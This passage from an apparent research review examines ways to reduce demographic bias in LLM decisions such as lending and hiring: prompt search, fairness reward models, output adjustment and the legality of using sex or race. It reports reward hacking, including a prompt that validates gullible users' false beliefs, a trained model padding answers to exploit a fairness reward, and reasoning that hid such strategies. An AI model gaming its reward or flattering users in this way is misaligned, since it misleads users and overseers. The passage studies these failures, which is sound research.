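The model lost no accuracy on TruthfulQA, but its gain on BBQ was modest. With three options per question, random guessing would score about 33%. Some of the reward model's training sentences also came from BBQ, which may have helped. When the experiment was repeated on Llama 3.2 3B, BBQ results got worse under all three training methods.

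TruthfulQA also doesn't test whether a model follows instructions. In one example, the prompt told the model to fill a gap in a sentence about an activist with "he/she", and the trained model wrote "the activist". Reddy and colleagues consider this a desirable way to avoid assuming a gender. But the model still didn't follow the instruction, and a reward that measures only bias doesn't penalise that.

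A reward with several parts can guard against this. *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* reports that Llama-3.1's fairness score rose from 0.74 to 0.93 with such a reward. The trained model scored 0.87 for fluency and 0.84 for relevance.

### Would these rewards work in a prompt search?

The nearest case is FaIRMaker, the system in *Auto-Search and Refinement*. Its judge, Llama 3.1 8B, only filtered phrases the search had already found, and it followed written criteria with no special training in fairness. In principle, a trained fairness model could replace the scorer at every step of a search, since it needs only the task model's outputs. Two differences could make it less effective in a search than in the experiments above.

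#### One prompt for every case

The weighted vote of Hall and colleagues can favour different reasoning for each person, while a prompt search has to choose one prompt for everyone. Suppose prompt A leads to reasoning that scores 0.95 for one applicant and 0.65 for another, and prompt B reverses those scores. Picking the better reasoning for each applicant gives an average of 0.95, but using either prompt for both gives 0.80. The gains from choosing among outputs therefore probably overstate what a prompt search could achieve. However, the search only has to run once, while the vote needs 32 chains of reasoning for every decision.

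A new prompt can also shift all the decisions in the same direction. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) tested anti-discrimination instructions on simulated admissions and hiring decisions. Two of them more than doubled the measured bias in hiring, while several others led the model to reject every applicant. If the model rejects everyone, there is no gap in approval rates between groups. The prompt could also score well on a measure of fair reasoning, as long as the model's reasons for rejection cited no stereotypes.

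A prompt that helps every group can still help some more than others. Cao and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling the model not to rely on stereotypes. In all eight combinations of model and test, accuracy rose for every age group, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened. For ChatGLM, it grew from 5.0 to 12.0 percentage points on one test. Scoring answers one at a time would capture the improvement but not the wider gap.

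#### Exploiting the scorer's mistakes

A learned scorer makes mistakes, and a longer search is more likely to find a prompt that benefits from them. A single chain that wrongly gets a high score is usually only one of 32 in the weighted vote, but a search can select a prompt because it regularly produces such chains.

Hall and colleagues expect the Fairness Reward Model to be most sensitive to reasoning that openly relies on a stereotype, and less likely to detect biases that appear only in statistical patterns. A prompt search using the model's scores could therefore find the instruction "never mention the applicant's race or sex", which would make the reasoning look fairer even if the decisions stayed the same.

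A chain's score is the average of its steps' scores, so padding a chain with harmless steps would also raise its score. A chain with one biased step at 0.40 and four harmless ones at 0.90 scores 0.80. Adding five more harmless steps at 0.90 raises the score to 0.85, although the biased step remains and may still decide the answer. In one real pair of chains, the chain that relied on a racial stereotype scored 0.7450, and the one that mentioned the stereotype but decided on other grounds scored 0.7443.

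A model trained with reinforcement learning has already exploited a fairness reward. Demir and colleagues tested four remedies, one of which averaged an answer's scores under both versions of a request. The model trained this way began adding unrequested paragraphs about race or gender, presumably because they scored well under both versions. A prompt search might exploit a scorer less, since it usually tries dozens or hundreds of prompts, while this training made 1,000 updates to the weights. A person can also read the winning prompt and notice a strange instruction.

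#### Where a learned scorer could help

Comparing paired answers seems the easiest part of this work to adapt. A search could run each candidate prompt on both versions of a request, swap the gendered or racial words, score both answers under the same version, and subtract the difference in scores from the reward. This needs no access to the task model's weights and no records of correct decisions. However, the word-swapping rules do not cover names, and the developer has to leave out requests where the answer should differ, such as some health questions.

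A lender can directly calculate the gap between groups in approvals and refusals, so it has little need for a learned fairness score there. A learned score would be more useful for free text, such as letters to applicants, where unequal treatment may appear in tone or in assumptions about what the reader can understand. The lender would still need to check the selected prompt with a different measure from the one used in the search.

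## Can bias be corrected after the prompt has been chosen?

A developer who finds a gap between groups after the search has ended can adjust the task model's outputs, tell the model to revise its own decisions, or edit the prompt, all without running the search again. Adjusting the outputs has the best evidence, at least for decisions with a fixed set of answers. But it needs labelled examples, and in some settings it may be illegal, because it can make a decision depend on a person's sex or race.

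### Adjusting the outputs

If the lender knows each applicant's sex and has a score for each application, it can set separate approval thresholds for women and men so that the approval rates match. Hardt and colleagues proposed this kind of correction for ordinary classifiers. Xian and colleagues adapted the idea to commercial language models, whose internals are closed, and to cases where the system doesn't have the person's sex or race when it decides.

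Their method uses the probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers. On Adult, it works as follows.

1. The task model reads a record without the sex field and answers a multiple-choice question about whether the person earns more than $50,000.
2. The model guesses the person's sex twice, once on the assumption that the income is above $50,000 and once on the assumption that it isn't.
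3. The software multiplies the probabilities of these answers to get four numbers, one for each combination of sex A and income Y, given the record x:

$$P(A=a, Y=y \mid x) = P(Y=y \mid x)\; P(A=a \mid Y=y, x)$$

4. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, adjusts the four numbers to fit labelled examples. The raw probabilities may fit the data poorly, and they can shift with the wording of the prompt.
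5. A fairness algorithm uses the adjusted numbers to fit a small classifier, which makes the final decision. The developer chooses how strictly to limit the gap.

The guess about sex gives the classifier a way to move the two approval rates separately. For demographic parity, the lender's final rule could be as simple as

$$\text{approve if}\quad P(\text{repays} \mid x) + c\,P(\text{woman} \mid x) > t$$

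Suppose c is 0.1 and t is 0.55. An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying gets the loan if the model assigns a 90% probability to the applicant being a woman, but not if it assigns a 90% probability to the applicant being a man.

Xian and colleagues build on proofs that an ideal fair classifier needs no information beyond these probabilities, but the proofs assume that the probabilities are correct, which is unlikely for a real model. The same four probabilities can be used for demographic parity, equalised odds, or equal true or false positive rates alone. If the applicant's sex is on the form, only the first question is needed.

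#### Data and results

The table shows how many labelled examples Xian and colleagues used to fit the classifiers on four of their five datasets. It also gives the gap before correction, in percentage points, for the most accurate classifier they obtained from a language model's probabilities or internal state.

| Dataset | Groups | Examples for fitting | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
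|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 2,000 | 17.7 | 8.3 |
| ACS Income | Race | 10,000 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| COMPAS | Race | 2,000 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| Bias in Bios | Sex | 20,000 | 9.0 | 49.0 |

They used between 1,000 and 20,000 further examples per dataset to choose among the classifiers.

Any developer can shrink a gap by giving a random share of people the most common answer, at a cost in accuracy. To compare methods, Xian and colleagues therefore measured how much accuracy each one kept above that of a constant answer as the permitted gap shrank:

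$$\text{score} = \frac{\int_0^v (v-u)\,\max\big(0,\; T(u)-b\big)\,du}{\int_0^v (v-u)\,(1-b)\,du}$$

where u is the permitted gap, T(u) the best accuracy within it, b the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, and v the gap of the most accurate classifier. The factor v − u gives more weight to small gaps. If a constant answer is right 76% of the time and a method keeps 82% accuracy however small the gap, its score is 6/24, or 0.25.

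The corrected classifiers generally did better than the random method, both with three open models and with GPT-4o. More capable models tended to give better results. Xian and colleagues published the trade-offs as curves, without exact figures for the accuracy lost at a given gap.

They also varied the number of labelled examples on Adult from 100 to 20,000, using two Llama models. With fewer than 1,000 examples, their method beat a conventional classifier fitted directly to the census fields. Their method learned from only four numbers per person, compared with 97 for the conventional classifier, so it was less likely to mistake chance patterns for real ones. With more data, the conventional classifier did better. A lender with thousands of past loans and known outcomes might therefore be better off without a language model.

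Leaving out the guesses about group membership usually gave a worse trade-off. COMPAS was an exception, probably because the model could barely infer race from the records. Its guesses were about 66% accurate when both races were weighted equally, compared with 50% by chance.

Xian and colleagues spent little effort on the wording of their prompts and did not test optimised ones. The method should still work with an optimised prompt, since it needs only the answers' probabilities. If a commercial service does not provide these probabilities, the developer can estimate them by sampling several answers or asking the model to state its confidence.

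### Asking the model to revise its decisions

Cherepanova and colleagues tried a correction that needs neither labelled examples nor probabilities. In their self-refinement method, the model gives answers for 40 people at once, then calculates the rate of positive answers for women and for men. If the rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, it changes some answers, ideally those for borderline cases.

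The method depends on the model's ability to reason, so the tests used two larger models, Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet. Each cell shows the result before and after the revision.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Equalised-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Llama 3 70B | 78% → 71% | 0.53 → 0.89 | 0.59 → 0.89 |
| Adult | Claude Sonnet | 79% → 73% | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.57 → 0.74 |
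| German credit | Llama 3 70B | 58% → 56% | 0.85 → 0.92 | 0.61 → 0.78 |
| German credit | Claude Sonnet | 66% → 63% | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.89 → 0.66 |
| ACS Coverage | Llama 3 70B | 61% → 60% | 0.81 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.64 |
| ACS Coverage | Claude Sonnet | 63% → 64% | 0.77 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.61 |
| ACS Income | Llama 3 70B | 75% → 74% | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.99 → 0.92 |
| ACS Income | Claude Sonnet | 76% → 75% | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.88 |

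The largest gains in parity came on Adult, but with a large loss of accuracy. Both models ended up less accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which would be correct 76% of the time.

On ACS Coverage, the parity ratio fell for both models. Cherepanova and colleagues don't explain why, but say the method depends heavily on the batch size and the 15-point limit. The limit applies to the difference between the positive rates, not their ratio. A batch with positive rates of 30% and 40% has a parity ratio of 0.75, but the 10-point difference would not trigger a revision. This could explain why the ratio didn't improve, but not why it fell.

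Small batches also trigger revisions by chance, which makes the model change answers to correct a bias it doesn't have. Suppose the model gives half of women and half of men a positive answer in the long run. In batches of 20 women and 20 men, the two rates will differ by more than 15 points about 27% of the time, and each of those batches will trigger a revision.

#### Why similar people may get different answers

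Suppose two women with identical finances apply for a loan, and the model at first refuses both. In the first woman's batch, it has approved far more men than women, so it changes her refusal to an approval. The second woman's refusal stands because men and women in her batch already have equal approval rates. Their outcomes differ only because of the other 39 people in each batch.

Similar people can also receive different decisions within a batch. If approving one more woman would bring the gap under the limit, and several women are equally close to the borderline, only one of them is approved. The model could also reduce the gap by withdrawing a man's approval. Cherepanova and colleagues warn that the method conflicts with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions.

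A fixed rule like the lender's formula doesn't depend on the batch, so two identical applications get the same answer. But the rule can still treat a man and a woman with the same finances differently.

### Reading and editing the prompt

An optimised prompt is usually readable text, so a person can delete a harmful instruction from it. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll tested this on reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what the developer wanted.

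One study ran the GEPA optimiser in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following it. In the second, a model had to criticise its own word puzzles, but admitting a flaw could lower its grade. In the third, simulated users described false or speculative ideas, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past.

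Most of the prompts that led to frequent hacking described the strategy openly. One told the model to check whether the user was a "Skeptic" or a "Believer", then to debunk the sceptic's ideas and validate the believer's. When Biddulph and Carroll instead trained a model's weights on the same rewards, its written reasoning revealed the strategy less consistently.

They then had a language model delete only the offending passages from the prompt. Hacking became less frequent and performance on the real task generally improved, while the flawed score fell.

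A lender with biased records should expect the same pattern. In the earlier example, deleting the rule against career breaks cuts agreement with the loan officers from 100% to 92.5% but makes the decisions more accurate about who is creditworthy. A lower score after such an edit is therefore not a reason to restore the rule.

This did not test social bias. The setting with sceptics and believers comes closest, because the prompt treated two kinds of user differently, but trust in AI is not a protected attribute.

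#### Bias that a reader could miss

Biddulph and Carroll found that an optimised prompt need not mention a behaviour the model already shows without instructions. A gap inherited from the seed prompt could likewise be impossible to detect by reading the optimised prompt.

Harmless-looking words can also bias a model's answers. After one deletion, a leftover instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" still tended to make the model endorse users' false beliefs. The mortgage prompts that Tripathy and Buckmann found also produced a racial gap without mentioning race.

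Some optimisers produce unreadable prompts. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) studied optimised prompts that contain strings of odd tokens but have much the same effect as ordinary prompts. Replacing tokens at random disrupted these prompts more than ordinary ones, so a developer can't safely delete the parts that look like nonsense. Biddulph and Carroll don't expect this problem with GEPA, because a language model writes GEPA's prompts.

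Adding a sentence to a prompt is no safer than deleting one. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* tested the instruction "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" and found that it increased the measured racial bias by 45% in simulated university admissions. A developer who edits a prompt by hand should therefore measure the bias again.

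### Is it legal to use sex or race in the correction?

Separate thresholds, the lender's formula and self-refinement can all change a decision because of the applicant's sex. US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (a seemingly neutral practice that puts one group at a substantial disadvantage). A developer who uses disparate treatment to remove disparate impact may therefore create a new legal problem.

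Section 2000e-2 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code has, since Congress amended it in 1991, forbidden employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or use different cutoff scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) write in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* that the rule applies even when the aim is affirmative action. An employer that set separate thresholds for women and men would clearly risk breaking it. The rule doesn't cover loans, so the lender would have to consult credit law.

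Inferring a person's sex instead of recording it may not help. Lohaus and colleagues argue that if a system treats groups differently, it doesn't matter how it obtained the group information. They cite *Hunt v. Cromartie*, a Supreme Court case about using location as a stand-in for race. They studied image classifiers, but their argument seems to cover the method of Xian and colleagues, in which the model's prediction of a person's sex affects the decision.

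#### Does building fairness in earlier avoid the problem?

Lohaus and colleagues trained image classifiers with a penalty for unequal rates of positive answers. In 71 of 72 experiments, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to recover from the network's internal state. For the fairest networks on one task, switching the estimated gender to the other group's typical value changed the answer for up to 30% of people, while retraining from a different random start changed it for only about 7%. These networks had learned to treat men and women differently, even though they were not given the person's gender when making decisions.

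A fairness-aware prompt search could raise the same objection. One sentence in the search by Cherepanova and colleagues told the model to assign high incomes to women and men with equal probability, which directs its attention to sex. The lender would be in a stronger position with a prompt that doesn't mention sex and is the same for everyone, even if the lender had used data on sex to select it.

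Legal scholars disagree about such cases. According to Lohaus and colleagues, Kroll and co-authors consider it safer to build fairness into the original design than to adjust scores afterwards. Bent argues that using racial data with a fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently, even if the data is used only in training.

#### The reply

Lohaus and colleagues also discuss Hellman's reply that disparate treatment depends on intent, so using a protected attribute in a decision can sometimes be acceptable. A developer could also challenge the original score. The courts ask whether "similarly situated" people received different treatment. If the lender's records understate women's creditworthiness, a man and a woman with the same score are not similarly situated, and the adjustment corrects an error. Lohaus and colleagues think this defence would work only in very narrow circumstances.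 They add that EU law allows more room to correct indirect discrimination, and call for reform in the United States.

There is also a practical argument for using the attribute openly. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) proved that the most accurate classifier within a given limit on the parity gap uses a separate threshold for each group. A system without access to a person's sex has to give up some accuracy or rely on stand-ins for it. In their synthetic example, a classifier discriminated by hair length.

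Removing sex and race from the input carries less legal risk, but it doesn't guarantee equal approval rates. It can still change decisions a great deal. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing them shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 logits, enough to turn an even chance of "yes" into 98% or 2%.

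### Post-hoc correction or a fairness-aware reward?

The table compares the three corrections with a fairness-aware search of the kind that Cherepanova and colleagues ran.

| | Data needed | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting outputs | Correct answers and group labels for hundreds or thousands of people | The gap stays close to the chosen limit, given enough data and certain assumptions | Several questions per decision |
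| Self-refinement | Each person's group, at the time of the decision | None | One revision per batch |
| Editing the prompt | A test set to check the edit | None | A reader's time and a new test |
| Fairness-aware search | Group labels, and a few correct answers to check accuracy | None | Many trial decisions, then one question per decision |

Whether it is cheaper to search for a fairer prompt or to adjust the outputs depends on how many people the system will assess. A search that tries 100 prompts on 1,000 people each uses 100,000 queries before the system goes into service, and one per applicant afterwards. Adjusting outputs on the Adult dataset takes three queries per person. That is 12,000 queries for the 4,000 examples that Xian and colleagues used for fitting and selection, and three for each applicant afterwards. If all queries cost the same, the search becomes cheaper after 44,000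 applicants.

Adjusting outputs gives the developer finer control. To try a stricter limit, the developer can refit the small classifier to the same probabilities without querying the language model again. Lohaus and colleagues saw a similar advantage with image classifiers when they required an 80% cut in the gap. Training with a fairness penalty met the target on one of eight tasks, while two methods that adjust outputs met it on all eight. A prompt search may have the same difficulty as the penalty, since one of the 12 searches by Cherepanova and colleagues fell far short of its target.

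Adjusting outputs doesn't work for free text such as refusal letters, which have no threshold to move. To correct bias in the letters, the lender would have to change the prompt, by hand or through an automated search.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by using a fairer prompt first and then using the fairness algorithm to remove the remaining gap, as Xian and colleagues suggest. The order matters because a new prompt changes the model's probabilities, so a classifier fitted under the old prompt may no longer keep the gap within the limit.

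## Are the reported fairness gains real, and do they carry over to other models?

Some of the gains are real, but others are no larger than chance would produce, and even the real ones may hold for only one model. Most of the evidence comes from Marchenko and Somov, who compared seed prompts with prompts written by optimisers such as APE, EvoPrompt and GEPA. They also compared the seed prompts with versions in which a one-line edit changed only how strict the prompt was. They measured a model's accuracy for each group, not whether groups received positive decisions at equal rates.

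A better score on a bias test can also mislead. Instructions against bias often make a model evasive, and some work in a simple test but fail in a realistic one.

### The best prompt and the worst group

Marchenko and Somov scored each group by balanced accuracy. For online comments, this is the average of two shares: the toxic comments that the model catches and the harmless ones that it passes. Researchers who want to help the weakest group usually report

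$$\text{best gain} = \max_{i \le N}\Big[\min_{g}\text{BA}_g(p_i) - \min_{g}\text{BA}_g(p_{\text{seed}})\Big]$$

where BA is balanced accuracy, g a group and p₁ to p_N the prompts they compared. The formula selects twice, taking the best of many prompts and, for each prompt, the lowest-scoring group. Both selections rely on measurements that contain chance errors.

Suppose that 36 prompts are all exactly as good as the seed prompt, and that chance typically moves each measured gain by 1.3 percentage points. About half will seem to beat the seed prompt, and if the errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will seem to gain nearly three points.

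Scores for the worst group are noisier than scores for the whole test, because each group makes up only part of the test data. Across the three benchmarks in the study, the best prompt's gain from chance alone was about three times as large in the worst group as on the whole test.

### How much could luck explain?

Marchenko and Somov estimated the effect of luck with a bootstrap, which reuses the test data to imitate fresh samples.

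1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original examples, allowing repeats. Use the same draw for every prompt.
2. Calculate each prompt's gain on the new set and subtract its gain on the original set. The remainder is chance error.
3. Record the largest remainder among the N prompts.
4. Repeat this 4,000 times.

The average of the recorded values is the chance baseline, the gain that the best prompt would show if no prompt were truly better than the seed. The noise ceiling is the value that only one draw in 20 exceeds. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B, with gains in percentage points.

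| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Spot toxic comments | Spot contradictions | Spot toxic comments |
| Groups | 8 identities | 10 genres | 6 languages |
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best worst-group gain | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Chance baseline | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Noise ceiling | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Draws in which luck did as well | 74% | 1.4% | 13% |

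Only the gain on MultiNLI is clearly larger than chance would produce, and the groups in that dataset are types of text. CivilComments comes closest to testing social fairness, because its groups include comments that mention women, Muslims or Black people. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts did worse than expected from chance alone.

The CivilComments prompts could have produced a real gain of one or two points that went unnoticed, because the margin of error was about 2.5 points in each direction. But the whole test, which has a much smaller margin, showed no improvement either. Its best gain was 0.7 points, compared with a chance baseline of 0.8, and five prompts were significantly worse than the seed prompt.

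The same correction would apply to the parity ratios that Cherepanova and colleagues reported, since they picked their prompts on the test data.

### A real gain that the score hid

Worst-group accuracy can also understate a gain. On multilingual toxicity, one prompt from GEPA considerably improved results for Amharic, which had the lowest score under the seed prompt.

| Language | Seed prompt | GEPA prompt |
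|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| German | 77.7% | 74.5% |
| Russian | 97.2% | 96.0% |
| Arabic | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| Hindi | 81.9% | 85.7% |
| Amharic | 72.1% | 78.2% |

Amharic gained a statistically significant 6.1 points. The lowest score for any language rose by only 2.4 points, from 72.1% to 74.5%, because German became the lowest-scoring language. German's drop could be due to chance.

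A developer who ranked prompts by their lowest group score would have preferred another GEPA prompt, which raised that score by 3.4 points but helped Amharic slightly less. Both measures are valid, but the lowest score can come from a different group under each prompt, while the Amharic score follows the group that started out worst off.

The GEPA prompt made the model better at telling toxic Amharic comments from harmless ones. It also made the model flag more Amharic comments, which would catch more toxic ones even without that improvement, but the one-line edits helped to rule this out as the only explanation. An edit that told the model to prefer "toxic" when unsure caught 76% of toxic Amharic comments and wrongly flagged 30% of harmless ones. The GEPA prompt caught 85% and wrongly flagged 29%.

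#### What happened to parity?

Marchenko and Somov did not report parity of decisions, but it can be roughly calculated from their published rates. Half of the test comments in each language are toxic, so a perfect model would flag half in each. The parity ratio, here the lowest flagging rate divided by the highest, rose from 0.62 to 0.76. The largest gap between languages in the share of toxic comments caught fell from 38.5 to 28.3 percentage points, but the largest gap in false alarm rates rose from 22.4 to 25.4 points.

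The model wrongly flagged 16% of harmless Amharic comments under the seed prompt and 29% under the GEPA prompt. A group's balanced accuracy can therefore rise even as the model treats some of its members worse.

### Why more groups make gains harder to find

To test the effect of the number of groups, Marchenko and Somov randomly divided the MultiNLI examples, along with the model's existing answers, into groups. Because the groups were random, a prompt that helped overall should have helped each group about equally.

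On the full test set, 17 of the 22 prompts written by optimisers were significantly better than the seed prompt. When the test set was split at random into ten groups, the typical number was zero. The average size of the changes stayed the same, but each group had only a tenth of the data, so its margin of error was about 3.2 (√10) times as large.

Dividing people more finely by race, age and sex has the same drawback. A developer may need these finer categories to find harm to a small group, but has to collect more examples to keep the same precision. If no group shows a significant gain, the reason may only be that the groups were too small.

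### The same prompts on other models

Four of the optimised prompts significantly raised balanced accuracy for the group that had scored worst with the seed prompt. Marchenko and Somov ran these prompts unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. With the seed prompt, both models were about as accurate as Gemma and did poorly on largely the same groups. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, for the group each prompt had improved. "Verbatim" is a MultiNLI genre, and an asterisk marks a significant change.

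| Prompt | Group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one run | Amharic | +6.1* | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| GEPA, another run | Amharic | +5.5* | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE | Verbatim | +3.2* | −3.4* | −3.4* |
| GEPA | Verbatim | +3.8* | −2.4* | 0.0 |

None of the gains carried over, and three of the eight results were significant losses. Luck in the original selection would be a poor explanation, because a lucky result usually falls back towards zero when researchers repeat the test, rather than becoming a significant loss. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the search had fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular mistakes.

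The evidence covers only four prompts and two tasks, but it is consistent with another result from the same study. On CivilComments, the study compared how 25 optimised prompts changed accuracy on whichever kind of comment, toxic or harmless, the model handled worse. It measured these changes very precisely on both Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, yet the changes on one model had a correlation of only 0.28 with those on the other.

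So a fairness test of an optimised prompt applies to the model the developer tested. If the lender moves to a cheaper model, or its supplier updates the current one, the lender needs to test the prompt again and may need to repeat the search.

### Seven checks for a reported gain

Marchenko and Somov turned their findings into seven checks. The first six use answers that the developer already has.

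1. Compare the prompts on the whole test, without groups. Look at balanced accuracy and at accuracy on the class that the model handles worse. If only the latter changes, the prompt has probably just made the model stricter or more lenient.
2. Shuffle the examples into random groups and repeat the analysis. If random groups give the same result, it has little to do with the real ones.
3. State how many prompts took part in the comparison, and report the chance baseline and noise ceiling next to the best gain.
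4. Resample the test data and count how often the same group comes out worst. With the CivilComments seed prompt, this happened in only 44% of resamples.
5. Repeat the analysis with a different number of groups, and report the margin of error each time.
6. Report the gain for the group that was worst under the seed prompt, as well as the gain in the lowest score.
7. Run the prompt on another model. This cost the researchers less than $2.50 per benchmark.

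A lender could adapt the bootstrap to a gap in approval rates. It would record the largest reduction in the gap that chance alone produces among the prompts it compared, then check whether its chosen prompt reduced the gap by more.

Studies should also report how they choose the winning prompt. Marchenko and Somov simulated 72 selection rules on the MultiNLI prompts. Without a penalty for long prompts, the winner significantly improved performance on the worst group in 75% of trials on average. With the penalty, it never did, because the penalty ruled out the best prompt, at 554 words.

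Intuition would have been an unreliable substitute for these checks. Of the 18 predictions the researchers wrote down before collecting data for their follow-up studies, five held, four held in part and nine failed.

### Matched pairs need a baseline too

In a matched-pair test, a changed answer may show only that the model is unstable. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

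They recommend comparing each swap with a paraphrase that changes about the same amount of text. They used this baseline to re-examine an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method can still detect bias, since they found a clear gender effect with it when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

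A prompt search that rewards fewer changed answers could succeed by making the model more consistent in general. That would be useful, but it would not show that the model relied less on gender.

### Does a lower bias score mean less bias?

An instruction to avoid bias assumes that the model can recognise bias. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by showing models BBQ questions with answers and asking whether the content was biased. Llama2-7B-Chat was good at spotting stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions, but it labelled more than 90% of the unbiased content as biased, including correct answers that the text supported. The researchers suggest that models react to words associated with bias, regardless of the text's meaning.

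They then tried three kinds of prompts meant to reduce bias. The table shows the results of asking models to reason step by step about how to avoid it. The BBQ bias scores are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Bias score, ambiguous questions | Accuracy, ambiguous questions | Accuracy, clear questions | "Unknown" answers, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 1.2 → 0.7 | 45% → 62% | 44% → 33% | 31% → 43% |
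| Mistral-7B | 3.0 → 0.7 | 36% → 85% | 77% → 37% | 13% → 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5 → 0.0 | 79% → 98% | 89% → 71% | 7% → 27% |

The prompt seems to work very well on ambiguous questions. But it also led to far more "unknown" answers when the text contained the answer, a side effect that Liu and colleagues found too. Even when the researchers removed the "unknown" option, the same prompt lowered Mistral's accuracy on clear questions from 88% to 66%.

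A search that rewarded a low bias score on ambiguous questions would select this prompt. For the lender, the equivalent would be a prompt that reduced the number of biased decisions by getting the model to refer most applications, including the easy ones, to a loan officer.

These models are old, and not every prompt made them evasive. When a prompt told Llama2-7B-Chat to reconsider its answers, its accuracy rose from 44% to 55% on clear questions but fell from 45% to 34% on ambiguous ones.

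#### Less bias by gender, more by race

In earlier work on free text, *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) also found that fairness instructions can backfire. They had models write biographies, reference letters and reviews of professors, and measured whether the texts described some groups as leading and acting, and others as warm and helpful. On their scale, 0 means no difference between groups.

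A fairness instruction lowered Llama 3's average bias score from 56.8 to 34.0, barely changed ChatGPT's (34.4 to 35.5), and raised Mistral's from 45.8 to 57.1. Some individual scores changed much more than the averages. In ChatGPT's reference letters, gender bias fell from 43.6 to 3.2 while racial bias rose from 8.0 to 51.4.

### Instructions that fail in realistic settings

Karvonen and Marks tested whether instructions against bias still work when the context changes. Their models read CVs with names that signalled race and gender, and decided whom to interview. They tried four instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

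In a simple version of the task, instructions against bias left almost no racial gap. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

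Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap. It returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although this test had to use an older Claude model. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing language about diversity from the company description made little difference.

The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning for those decisions never mentioned race or gender.

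Optimisers also often add detail to a prompt, so a fairness sentence in the seed prompt could fail in the same way by the end of a search.

#### Editing the model's internal state

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a method that doesn't depend on wording. They found the direction in the model's hidden states that separates the groups, then moved every hidden state to the midpoint along it:

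$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\big(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\big)\,u_d$$

where v is the hidden state, u the direction for attribute d (race or gender) and b the midpoint. They found the directions using simple made-up cases, and the method still worked on real CVs with company details. It kept the gap below 2.5 points in every test.

Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it may not suit every task, since *Fair on the Surface?* found that a similar edit increased the differences between film recommendations.

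### Do newer models follow these instructions better?

The closest later test is a study of hiring in Japan, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, in which Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score 60 CVs from 1 to 10 under men's and women's names. CVs with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender reduced the difference to 0.14, which was not a significant change.

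Deleting the names removed nearly all of the difference because it made the two versions identical, but it also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction, so a search might find a better one.

*RupeeBias* suggests that the language of the prompt matters too. A fairness instruction reduced bias in most models but increased it in GLM 5.1, and one fewer model got worse when the questions were in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

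#### Models differ in which group they favour

The same instruction may also be right for one model and wrong for another. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of job applications each, with no instruction against bias in the prompt. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White-associated names by 2.1 percentage points. The models released from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender.

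Suppose a search on GPT-3.5 found a sentence that raised the approval rate for Black-associated names by two points, almost closing that model's gap. The same effect on Llama-3.1-8B, where the gap already favours those names, would widen it from three points to five.

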